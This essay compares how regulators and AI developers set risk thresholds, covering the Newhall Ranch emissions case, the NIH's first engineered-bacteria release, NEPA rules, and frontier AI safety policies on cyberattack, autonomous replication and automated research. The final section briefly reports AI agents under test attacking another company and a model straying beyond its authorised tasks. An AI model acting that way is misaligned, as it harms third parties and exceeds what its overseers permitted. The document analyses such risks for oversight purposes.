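Suppose that new development accounts for a fifth of emissions. If existing sources can cut theirs by 25 per cent, new development must cut its emissions by 45 per cent, and Newhall Ranch fails. If existing sources can cut theirs by 30 per cent, new development needs to cut by only 25 per cent, and Newhall Ranch passes. The court did not claim to know which case was closer to the truth. It could not say that the department's conclusion was wrong, but it found no logical argument that the conclusion was right.

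The forecast for the project had a second gap. The department's business-as-usual version of Newhall Ranch had the same housing density as the surrounding Santa Clarita Valley. The real design was denser, so its residents would drive less, and the department counted the difference as a saving. But it had not shown that the statewide forecast assumed such low densities. If the board had assumed denser housing, the department was crediting the project with a saving that the state had already counted. The project would have fallen short of 29 per cent if its business-as-usual figure had been lower by about 11,000 tonnes, or less than 3 per cent.

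Justice Corrigan, who dissented on this point, thought the majority was second-guessing a technical judgement that the law leaves to the agency. The majority answered that an agency may choose its method, but if it relies entirely on one quantitative method to find an effect insignificant, it must research and document the figures the method depends on. The majority's view seems better, because the department was free to choose among several methods and the court asked only for a reason to think that the chosen one measured what the department said it did. San Diego County's threshold of 110 car trips failed in 2025 because it lacked the same kind of evidence.

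### What replaced the percentage

The court suggested several options. An agency could use the data behind the statewide forecast to work out what emissions reductions a new development in a particular place would have to contribute. It could rely on a project's compliance with state regulations, but only for the emissions those regulations govern. Building efficiency rules, for example, do not cover the traffic a project generates, and transport produced almost 40 per cent of the state's emissions. A local government could write a climate plan for its whole area and judge projects against that. Or an agency could use a numerical threshold such as the Bay Area's 1,100 tonnes, which Newhall Ranch would have exceeded about 245 times over. The department could still have approved a project that exceeded the threshold if it found that the benefits outweighed the unavoidable harm.

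A borrowed threshold also goes out of date. The judges warned that consistency with a goal for 2020 would become a weaker guide over time, especially for long-term projects that would not begin operating for several years. The business-as-usual forecast was becoming outdated too. Justice Chin had argued in dissent that the ruling would delay an unusually green project. The Supreme Court of California replied, in an order of February 2016, that the forecast assumed building standards, vehicle standards and sources of electricity that stricter ones had since replaced. A cut of 31 per cent from that forecast did not mean that Newhall Ranch would emit 31 per cent less than other projects that developers could actually build. An ordinary project looks better against a forecast that assumes no action each time the general standard improves. The litigation continued until at least December 2017,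 seven years after the department's approval, when an appeal court affirmed the trial court's judgment on the returned case, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

In April 2022 the Bay Area air district replaced its 1,100-tonne limit for land-use projects with a set of design requirements. A new project must use no natural gas, avoid wasteful energy use, provide for charging electric vehicles and keep the driving it generates well below the regional average, or it can comply with a local climate plan that meets the state's criteria. The district based these requirements on what new buildings would have to do as their share of reaching carbon neutrality by 2045, which is close to the derivation that was missing at Newhall Ranch. The requirements came twelve years after the first threshold, and an official can check most of them from a set of plans.

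### The first planned release of engineered bacteria

In the mid-1970s, the NIH began overseeing research on recombinant DNA, which is genetic material that scientists have transferred from one organism to another. Its 1976 guidelines banned the deliberate release of any organism containing such DNA. In 1978 it allowed its director to waive the ban for experiments that presented "no significant risk to health or the environment". Commentators asked for more definite standards, and the director referred the request to an advisory committee of scientists, which had still not produced any seven years later.

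In September 1982 two scientists at Berkeley, Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, asked the NIH for permission to spray altered bacteria on potatoes, tomatoes and beans. Natural bacteria of this type help frost form on leaves, and the researchers hoped to protect the crops by displacing them with altered bacteria that would not. Members of the NIH's review committee questioned the number of sites, the lack of information and the possible effects on rainfall, and the committee recommended approval by seven votes to five, with two abstentions. The NIH director postponed his decision. The scientists resubmitted the proposal with one test site instead of six, the committee voted 19 to 0 for approval, and the director approved the experiment in June 1983. It would have been the first NIH-approved release, because two earlier approvals, for modified crop plants, had not led to releases.

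The Foundation on Economic Trends and other opponents obtained an injunction in May 1984, days before the experiment was due to start. On appeal, *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (Wright, 1985) found that the NIH's review had largely omitted what would happen if the bacteria spread. The only recorded discussion was one sentence in the committee's minutes, which said that insects or wind might carry some bacteria away, but that the number of living cells would be very small and natural processes would limit their survival. The reviewer had taken that sentence almost word for word from the scientists' proposal.

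That sentence addressed how many bacteria might escape, but not what they might do afterwards. A very small quantity of a chemical pollutant is often a good reason to expect little harm, but bacteria multiply. The NIH had warned in its 1976 environmental impact statement that an escaped organism might find a suitable niche and spread, and that stopping the experiments would not then stop the organism. Yet the agency failed to assess this hazard in the first case where it arose. A congressional subcommittee had also concluded in February 1984 that the committee's expertise limited its ability to evaluate environmental hazards, so a unanimous vote by its members was weaker evidence than it appeared.

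The University of California defended the review by arguing that chemically altered bacteria that did not trigger frost had caused no trouble, and that such bacteria also occur in nature. Wright responded by citing the scientists' proposal, which recommended the engineered version because it was more genetically stable and better able to compete. The evidence from the older organisms was weakest on these two properties, which were the reasons for testing the new one.

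The court upheld the injunction against the Berkeley experiment only until the NIH had seriously evaluated the risk from bacteria leaving the site. It did not find that the bacteria were dangerous, set a level of acceptable risk, or order a full impact statement, though it thought the facts weighed heavily in favour of one. It lifted the lower court's ban on approving other releases, since the NIH might yet review each of them properly. The NIH had to consider whether to write a single impact statement covering the whole technology, but it did not have to write one.

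Judge MacKinnon agreed with the result but had reservations. He understood why specialists had voted 19 to 0 for releasing organisms substantially the same as some already living at the site. The NIH had published a notice and invited comments, and the opponents had sent none. If they had raised their concerns then, he wrote, the agency would probably have answered them and the court might not have needed to rule. He also feared that such lawsuits would cripple a promising science. His complaint about the opponents is fair, but the NIH had already described the hazard itself and did not need them to point it out.

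In March 1986 a federal court upheld a permit that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued for tests of altered bacteria. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986), the judge found that the permit complied with the federal pesticide law, which was much older than the technology. But *Deliberate Release* (1988), a law journal article, records that Monterey County imposed a moratorium in 1986 on a field test of the frost-resisting bacteria and forced it to move elsewhere. It also records that the first approved field test of altered bacteria began in 1987.

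### The federal factor for unknown risks

Wright had one federal rule that addressed novelty directly. The Council on Environmental Quality, an advisory body in the president's office, had issued it in 1978, and it made highly uncertain effects and "unique or unknown risks" a factor in judging significance. An ordinary threshold requires an estimate to compare with it, but this factor made the lack of a good estimate a reason for further review. Wright cited it when he held that the NIH could not declare the effects of a release unknown and stop there.

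The factor had no level attached, so courts had to decide how much uncertainty was enough. Tsuda, in *Administrative Bulkheads* (2021), found that they had come to compare expected harm, the size of each possible effect multiplied by its probability and then added up:

E = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + …

This works well when everyone agrees that a probability is tiny, but not when the probability is unknown, as it was for the bacteria. Courts also disagreed about which remote dangers an agency had to consider. In 2006 a federal appeal court ruled that nuclear regulators could not exclude the risk of a terrorist attack on a fuel store from their review by calling it unquantifiable. Three years later another appeal court accepted that an attack from the air was too remotely connected to the relicensing of a power station to need review.

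Tsuda, a lawyer, proposed a rule for such cases. Agencies would presume that an effect is significant if it could spread beyond one locality and damage a larger natural system, and would have to produce evidence to rebut the presumption. He reasoned that regulators can survive local mistakes and learn from them. One advantage of the rule is that an official can often tell whether a hazard could spread long before anyone can estimate its probability. Its drawback is that almost anything alive might spread, so the rule's effect would depend heavily on how easily an agency could rebut the presumption.

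The federal Council on Environmental Quality, by contrast, dropped the reference to uncertainty from its regulations in July 2020, as Tsuda records, and revised them again in 2022 and 2024. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order that the council had cited as its authority to make binding rules. The council then removed its regulations altogether, and confirmed the removal in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). No significance factor now binds every federal agency. The council has published guidance and model procedures, but agencies do not have to follow them, as the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* (2026) notes. The guidance advises agencies that they need not analyse effects from other projects separate in time or place. That advice is poorly suited to a hazard like greenhouse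 gases, because the harm comes from many projects together.

Under a 2023 amendment to the National Environmental Policy Act, an agency must prepare an environmental assessment, the shorter form of review, if the significance of a proposed action's effects is unknown. An agency must therefore still examine an unfamiliar hazard, unless an exemption applies. But uncertainty now leads to the shorter review, whereas under the 1978 factor it counted in favour of the full one. Courts also have less power to correct a poor assessment, because in May 2025 the US Supreme Court told them to give "substantial deference" to agencies' reasonable conclusions in environmental reviews. A case like *Heckler* might still succeed, because the NIH had reached no conclusion about the effects of dispersal for a court to defer to.

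### Exemptions and extraordinary circumstances

Most federal actions never reach an assessment because they fall within a categorical exclusion. The 2023 amendments define this as a category of actions that an agency has determined "normally" does not have a significant effect. The word "normally" allows exceptions, as it does in California's section 15064.7. Agencies provide for them by checking for "extraordinary circumstances", features of a particular action that suggest it may have a significant effect although others of its type do not.

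In a 2026 notice, the Department of the Interior described the procedure at one of its bureaus, which manages federal land. The bureau first decides whether an exclusion covers the action, then checks for extraordinary circumstances. If it cannot exclude the action after that check, it prepares an assessment or a full statement.

This device has survived better than the factor for unknown risks. When the Department of the Interior (2026) rewrote its procedures in February 2026, the council's regulations were no longer in force. The department moved most of its procedures into a handbook but kept the exclusions and the extraordinary circumstances check in binding regulations. Perkins Coie's *Department of the Interior Finalizes Major Overhaul of NEPA Implementing Regulations*, a law firm's summary, notes that a bureau may now rely on another agency's decision to exclude substantially the same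 action without repeating the check. That saves work on routine projects, but the check exists to find what is different about a particular case, and a bureau that skips it has to trust that the two actions do not differ in any important way.

The check for extraordinary circumstances also relied on a list. A copy of the regulation that CustomsMobile updated shortly before the February rule gave nine criteria, so officials were using one list to find exceptions to another. Some criteria were broad, such as the first, which covered any significant impact on public health or safety, whatever its cause. The responsible official decided whether a criterion applied. California's court had objected in 2002 to an exception that only the agency could invoke, and an exception controlled by one official has the same weakness if that official hasn't noticed anything unusual.

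An exclusion is also only as reliable as the agency's experience of what that type of action normally does. The government conceded in *Heckler* that no exclusion covered the release of engineered bacteria, and it had little basis for claiming one, since nobody had released any. The harder case is a new activity that resembles an old one closely enough for an official to place it in the existing category.

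### Borrowing, inventing and waiting

The department could justify borrowing AB 32's goal to judge Newhall Ranch, but not the 29 per cent figure. AB 32 expressed a public decision about how much the state should emit, so it was sensible to judge a single project by its contribution to that goal. The 29 per cent figure was calculated to answer a different question and relied on assumptions about old buildings and housing density that the department had not examined. The EPA's use of pesticide law for engineered bacteria suggests that procedures can also be borrowed fairly safely, because a permit system obliges officials to examine each new organism, whereas a borrowed limit lets them avoid doing so. With so few cases, this is only a pattern worth checking for.

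A new threshold avoids the mismatch because the agency can design it for the projects it expects. The Bay Area's 1,100-tonne limit was meant for land-use projects from the start. But it led to a dispute over the district's right to issue it, and for years the district itself did not recommend it. An agency with one unusual case may not need a number. The NIH could have satisfied the court with a serious written evaluation of what the bacteria would do if they spread, which would probably have taken less time than the appeal.

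The effect of waiting for a standard depends on what is allowed in the meantime. From 1976 to 1978 the NIH banned releases by default, so the lack of a standard delayed research but exposed nobody to the hazard. After 1978 the director could waive the ban for any experiment he found to present no significant risk, and he approved three releases this way before the committee had set its standards. California's agencies could not wait for a standard, because developers kept applying and the law required a decision on each project. The state issued guidance in 2010, which called for a careful judgement and left the choice of threshold to the agencies.

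## How AI developers write capability thresholds in advance

When the NIH received the first proposal to spray engineered bacteria on crops, it had no standard for judging the proposal. AI developers try to avoid that position by describing dangerous capabilities before any model has them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), for example, specifies which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. To write such a threshold, a developer has to predict how the harm would come about, so thresholds can only cover hazards that somebody has already thought of.

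### From a feared outcome to a test

To write a capability threshold, a developer chooses a severe outcome, describes a route to it, names the capability that would make that route possible, picks tests for that capability, and attaches safeguards. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) goes through all of these steps for cyberattack. METR wrote the draft for a hypothetical developer and warns that it does not consider the contents state of the art or sufficient to make the risks acceptable.

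In METR's example, the feared outcomes are damage to critical infrastructure, large-scale data theft and widespread disruption. Automation would let attackers do cheaply what now takes teams of skilled people, until defenders could not keep up. The threshold is therefore the ability to carry out damaging attacks autonomously, at no more than the cost of hiring human experts. The developer treats it as crossed when a model can solve, with 50 per cent reliability, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Before building such a model, the developer must secure its weights against most malicious attackers. Before releasing it, the developer must check the identity of any customer who wants its advanced hacking abilities.

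Someone has to think of an outcome before a developer can write a threshold for it. OpenAI tries to cover unforeseen threats with its highest level, Critical, which it reserves for capabilities that create a "qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent" (quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). But OpenAI sets its Critical thresholds within the categories of harm it already tracks, so they can cover new ways of causing those harms but not other kinds of harm.

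Developers also have to foresee the route to harm. Google DeepMind analyses the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and sets each threshold at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow one. This helps because a model without those capabilities cannot take that path, whoever is using it. But an unforeseen path might require different, perhaps lesser, capabilities.

A test is usually narrower than the capability it stands for. In METR's example, the capability includes a condition about cost, but the test measures only how hard the challenges are and how often the model succeeds. A model that solved enough of them would reach the threshold even if it cost ten times as much as a human expert. Missing a capability is a more serious error, and it could happen if a model failed the chosen challenges but was good at a kind of attack they do not include.

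Anthropic stopped using predefined tests in October 2024. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), such tests could miss emerging risks or be too cautious, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. The company decided instead to make a positive case that each new model was far enough below every threshold. Under version 2.2, if it could not make that case, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. This rule favours caution when there is doubt, much as California's fair argument test does at the screening stage, but it applies only to hazards that have a threshold.

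Anthropic carried out a full assessment when a model showed a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of progress it applied to automated tests in risky domains, or when six months of improvements to an existing model had accumulated. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order an assessment at any time. A model with an unusual hazard but an ordinary increase in effective compute would therefore get a full assessment early only if the officer saw a reason to order one.

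Safeguards are designed around an assumed source of danger. An identity check addresses the risk from customers, but would do nothing about a model that broke into a computer network without being asked. Anthropic has since stopped writing lists of controls for future capabilities, which it found "overly rigid". It now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make about the risk, and which attackers that argument should address.

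The consequences of reaching a threshold also affect how a developer reads the evidence. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that, in the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Such a commitment gives a threshold force, but it also gives the company a commercial reason to conclude that its model has not reached the threshold. Looser wording makes that conclusion easier to defend.

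### The wording on cyberattack

Cyberattack is a good hazard for comparing developers because almost all of them consider it but write about it differently. Anterola and colleagues set out the wording in OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's of September 2025 and Anthropic's of February 2026. Anthropic has since revised its policy several times, but version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, still contains no cyber threshold.

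| Policy and level | A model crosses the threshold if it | Stated as | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI version 2, High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws | What the model can do | No stated baseline |
| OpenAI version 2, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | What the model can do | No stated baseline |
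| Google DeepMind version 3.0 | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Added harm | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic version 3.4 | No threshold | – | – |

Anterola and colleagues judge that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's single threshold describe roughly the same amount of harm. The other two policies have no equivalent to OpenAI's Critical level.

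OpenAI's High level depends on what counts as a "reasonably hardened" target, and Google DeepMind's threshold depends on what counts as "severe", but neither company defines its term. OpenAI's wording is still specific enough for an outside tester to build a reasonably hardened network and see whether the model can break into it unaided. To check Google DeepMind's threshold, a tester would first need an estimate of how much damage attackers would do with and without the model.

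OpenAI's High level also covers more than the skills it names. Its definition lists automating attacks and finding flaws after the word "including", so other ways of removing a bottleneck could count. But a developer will naturally build its tests around the examples it has written down.

### What a model can do, or the harm it adds

The earlier phishing example showed that a threshold for exploiting software flaws can miss an increase in successful break-ins by another method. A new route to harm need not involve breaking in at all. For each type of attack *j*, Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected annual harm as

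E[H_j] = N_j × P_j × h_j

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the average loss when it does. The harm that AI adds is the total with AI minus the total without it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that extortionists make 10,000 attempts a year on small firms, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The expected harm is $20 million a year. A model that negotiates with victims might free the criminals to make four times as many attempts. A model that finds software flaws might make each attempt four times as likely to succeed. A model that sorts through stolen files for the most embarrassing ones might quadruple the average loss. Each model would add $60 million to the expected harm, raising it to $80 million a year.

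Tests of hacking skill would easily detect only the model that finds flaws. The negotiator arguably meets OpenAI's definition of High, because it removes a bottleneck to scaling up attacks, but a test built on OpenAI's two examples would miss it. The file-sorting model seems to fall outside the definition, because it doesn't make attacks more numerous or more successful. A threshold for added harm covers all three models if the total harm is large enough, so, as worded, it is better suited to new routes to harm.

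Much of that advantage disappears if the risk model leaves out the new route. In their main calculations, Anterola and colleagues let AI increase the number of attacks and, for some types of attack, the chance of success, but they hold the loss per successful attack constant. On that assumption, the file-sorting model adds nothing to the estimated risk. They also give a more general formula in which all three quantities can change, which an evaluator who suspected this kind of harm could use.

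The estimates are also very uncertain. The paper estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, which the researchers treat as a lower bound. A model that added $1 billion of harm a year would increase the central estimate by 0.2 per cent, too little to detect in the totals. A developer therefore has to infer the added harm from how the model performs in tests. The best public test the researchers found is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, and they caution that it does not directly measure how often real crimes would succeed. They found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons.

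A developer with a harm threshold thus relies on capability tests, as does one with a capability threshold. The wording still matters when an evaluator finds something unexpected. Under a capability threshold, she can truthfully report that the model lacks the named ability and stop there, whereas under a harm threshold she must also ask whether the finding would lead to more damage. The water agency in Amador County was in a position like that of an evaluator with a capability threshold, because it had measured the streams' loss of flow but no criterion required it to say whether the loss mattered.

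### How a hazard gets onto the list

In its December 2025 survey of twelve companies' policies, METR also listed the hazards each one covers. Eleven cover biological weapons or a broader category containing them, and eleven cover some form of cyberattack or malicious software. Six cover the automation of AI research, and only two, Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's, cover manipulation or persuasion. Cohere's policy is unusual in concentrating on more familiar harms, including child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code.

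The companies give only general descriptions of how they choose. For each category it tracks, OpenAI develops a threat model (an account of how severe harm could arise) and sets thresholds where a capability would meaningfully increase the risk. An internal advisory group approves the threat models. Anthropic based the choices in version 2.2 on commissioned research, advice from experts and forecasters, published work, internal discussions, and conversations with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum. Those conversations may partly explain why the lists are so alike. If so, the agreement on biological weapons and cyberattack is weaker evidence than if each company had reached it independently.

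Developers also need to understand a hazard well enough to write a threshold for it. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but left persuasion out because the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood". This is a reasonable ground for not inventing a number, but requiring such understanding before a hazard can be listed at all makes new hazards, which people understand least, less likely to be included. Google DeepMind included manipulation a few months later, which suggests that companies differ over how much understanding is enough.

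The opposite risk is writing a threshold too early, as Anthropic's threshold for autonomous replication shows. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards if a model could copy itself onto other servers and keep itself running. In October 2024 the company reduced this trigger to a checkpoint, which would prompt more testing and faster preparation but no automatic change in safeguards. It said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer believed the original level of ability called for the stronger safeguards. The early threshold did at least give the company something to test for and revise.

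Anthropic put off setting a threshold for cyberattack capabilities. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the company's October 2024 policy, notes that the policy listed "Cyber Operations" among the capabilities that "require significant investigation". In May 2025, version 2.2 kept it on that list. It described the capability as the power to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", such as by finding chains of previously unknown software flaws, developing complex malware or directing large, hard-to-detect intrusions. Anthropic did not yet know where the threshold should be or which safeguards it should trigger. The company added that stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary, for instance because defenders could use the same abilities.

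In the meantime, Anthropic promised to consult specialists, test its models before or after release, and consider restricting access to any with advanced cyber abilities. It hoped to publish updates about every six months. The plans did not require it to hold a model back while the question remained open. This left more of the burden of waiting for an answer on the people a cyberattack might harm, whereas the NIH's early ban on releases had placed that burden on researchers.

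Anthropic never set the threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, sixteen months after the October 2024 version, and Anterola and colleagues found that it dropped the category without resolving the question. Version 3.4 has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for new types. The third covers misaligned AI systems in positions where they could carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences, and the fourth covers the automation of research in important fields. The new table also omits radiological and nuclear weapons, which version 2.2 grouped with chemical and biological weapons.

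Anthropic still assesses cyber risk. To comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyber offence and has a system of tiers for evaluating models against each risk. The framework came out on 19 December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan*, 2025), two months before Anthropic dropped the category from its voluntary policy. Anthropic's June 2026 proposals for new legislation would require developers of the most capable models to test for four categories of catastrophic risk, including offensive cyber operations (Anthropic, 2026).

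Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyber threshold, but the company does have criteria for cyber risk in its legal document. The scope of the voluntary policy may explain the difference. Anthropic wants that policy to focus on its highest-priority catastrophic risks, and it uses "catastrophic" for harms such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Most cyberattacks fall far short of that. However, Anthropic also describes the voluntary policy as its view of best practice, even where that goes beyond the law, yet the legal document covers more on cyber risk.

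### How far the frameworks agree

In METR's comparison, the twelve policies look fairly similar in outline. All of them include safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a plan for updating the policy, and eleven include measures to protect model weights. Of the nine with capability thresholds, all but Magic's and xAI's also commit the company to testing in a way that brings out a model's full capabilities. Less thorough testing can make a model appear to be below a threshold it has already crossed.

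*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* looks more closely at how much the policies commit the companies to. Six researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management, scored twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria and gave a written reason for each score. The criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process.

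Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it adopted the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion. The gap between this combined score and the median was largest in governance (75 per cent against 20) and smallest in risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds (39 per cent against 17). One explanation the researchers offer is that developers can borrow forms of governance from other industries but still have to work out how to analyse the risks of frontier AI.

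Two of the weakest areas bear directly on novel hazards. Most companies scored close to zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their policies concentrate on predefined categories. All twelve scored below 25 per cent for stating how much risk they will accept, and often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A company that neither searches for new hazards nor states a limit has little basis for deciding what to do when its testers report something unexpected, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

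These scores should be read with some caution. The researchers measured companies' written promises, and companies may do more or less than they promise. They also scored whether a commitment was present but did not rate its quality, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement. They took their standard from an earlier framework that shares an author with the evaluation, so a low score partly reflects disagreement with that framework. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. The finding on unknown risks is probably the most robust, since anyone can check whether a policy describes a way of looking for them.

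Vague wording also has a legal advantage. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although the researchers note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that promises to stop at a particular test score takes on more legal risk than one that promises to act "as appropriate". If the law penalises companies only for breaking promises they chose to make, it may discourage them from making those promises precise enough to be useful.

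The evaluation also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. Unless a company publishes its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standard. Anthropic publishes both, so outsiders can follow a difficult threshold through several versions. Version 3.0 referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. After readers asked about the wording, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the phrase meant twice the usual rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, rather than twice the productivity of researchers.

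Anthropic illustrates the difference with an example. If developers normally triple both the computation they use and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, the effective scale of AI training grows ninefold a year. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, so scale would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times. In July 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold again, so that a model would not cross it if overall progress were constant or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It reasoned that other causes of slowdown might continue to cancel out the effect of AI, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". This is a defensible reading of the danger Anthropic has in mind, runaway acceleration, but it also removes one way a model could have crossed the threshold. Outsiders can debate that change because Anthropic recorded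 it.

### Context and the choice of baseline

Ziosi and colleagues' objection that a capability is only a proxy for risk applies especially to general-purpose models. Conventional safety standards start with a product's intended use, its likely users and the conditions in which it will operate. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a frontier model can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect it to and which other systems it works with. They also report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A test score from one setting may therefore be a poor guide to another.

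OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend partly on context. One refers to reasonably hardened targets, and what counts as reasonably hardened depends on the state of the world's defences. An unchanged model could therefore cross that threshold in one year and fall below it a few years later because defenders had improved. But the thresholds don't take into account how many people have access to the model or how many of them want to attack anyone.

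Developers still use capabilities for several reasons. Microsoft prefers qualitative capability thresholds because they are flexible across different models and contexts while the understanding of risk is still developing. A developer also controls what its model can do far more directly than it controls the number of criminals or the quality of a hospital's software. Companies that sign the EU Code must define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and may add estimates of risk. They must also define at least one tier that their model has not yet reached.

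Google DeepMind's method implies the best argument for capability thresholds. If a harm really requires a certain ability, a model without that ability does not pose that risk in any context, and nobody needs to estimate how many attackers there are. Context starts to matter once the model has the ability. The threshold then prompts a closer look, and the developer needs to analyse the actual risk to decide what to do next.

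Thresholds that measure what a model adds need a baseline, and the companies have chosen different ones. OpenAI's High level for biological and chemical weapons compares the help a model gives with that from tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares expected harm with the harm expected in a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for new types of chemical and biological weapons compares the model with the best AI of 2023. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the answer seems to depend on what other models can already do.

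The choice of baseline can determine whether a model passes. Suppose that, with the tools of 2021, an attack had a 1 per cent chance of success, and that no developer will release a model that adds more than two percentage points. Six developers then release models in turn, each adding 1.5 points to what was possible before. If each developer compares its model with the previous release, all six models pass, and the attack's chance of success reaches 10 per cent. If they compare their models with the tools of 2021, the second model fails because it brings the total increase to three points. Ziosi and colleagues warned about this kind of unnoticed rise in total risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* makes a related criticism, that measuring risk relative to competitors could lead companies to weaken their standards together.

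A serious argument for the moving baseline is that when the sixth developer makes its decision, people can already use the other five models, so holding back would prevent only the last 1.5 points. Anthropic argues that if one company stops while others go on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the more careful company will lose its ability to do safety research. It gave this as its reason for dropping, in its 2026 policy, the promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what competitors do.

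A fixed baseline measures the total risk AI has created, while a moving baseline measures how much difference a single company's decision would make. A developer needs both, and it seems safest to calculate the fixed one first, because a company that starts by comparing itself to its rivals may never report the total.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires the company to assess the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, and to acknowledge when that risk is significant, even if the model adds little to the risk from what rivals have already released. If the industry's total risk is high and the company relies partly on a comparison with competitors to justify going ahead, it must explain the comparison, set out the benefits, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board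 and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve. The trust can also ask for an external review. Outsiders with good evidence that the comparison is wrong can publish it, but the policy gives them no power to make the company reconsider.

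## AI systems that existing thresholds did not fit

Between July and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made three decisions for which their written thresholds were hard to apply or did not determine what to do. Anthropic had to judge whether AI was speeding up the company's own research to a dangerous degree. OpenAI had to respond when agents it was testing attacked another company. Two months later, it had to decide whether to release a model that strayed from its authorised tasks more than OpenAI wanted.

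### Two tests for automated research

If AI models do much of the work of building better models, each generation may arrive sooner than the last and leave people less time to check it. Anthropic wrote its threshold for automated AI research to give early warning of this. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company can reach the threshold in two ways. The first is to have a single model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second depends on the pace of improvement across models. Anthropic reaches the threshold this way if it observes or expects two years of baseline progress in one year, AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

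"Baseline" here covers both the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has actually made without such help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best model's score on some index would be expected to rise by 10 points a year without such help, and that the fastest sustained rise without it was 13 points a year. A gain of 20 points in a year would double the first rate but not the second. Doubling both would take a gain of 26 points.

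Anthropic's clarification that it meant the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity, makes a large difference. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled over the same period. Staff may exaggerate, but even if they are right, progress need not be 12 times as fast, since a researcher who writes code quickly may still have to wait days for an experiment to finish.

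Anthropic told METR that this acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people and much less from AI working alone, so the test for a single model would have missed most of it. METR (2026) had pointed out this gap in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. It also found the evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

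### From "not crossed" to "met"

Anthropic's confidence that it was below the threshold fell during the year. In April it published a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards, for Claude Mythos Preview. *Overview*, a summary of that card, records that Anthropic judged the threshold "not crossed" with less confidence than ever before. The rate of improvement on an index of benchmark scores had risen by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the analyst placed the bend in the trend. Most of that range is above two, so Anthropic's conclusion rested largely on the cause of the acceleration, which it attributed to advances by human researchers.

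In July Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold either, and was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. By then the pace test mattered more than tests of individual models. A commentary on the company's next risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the best task-based evaluations had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish between them.

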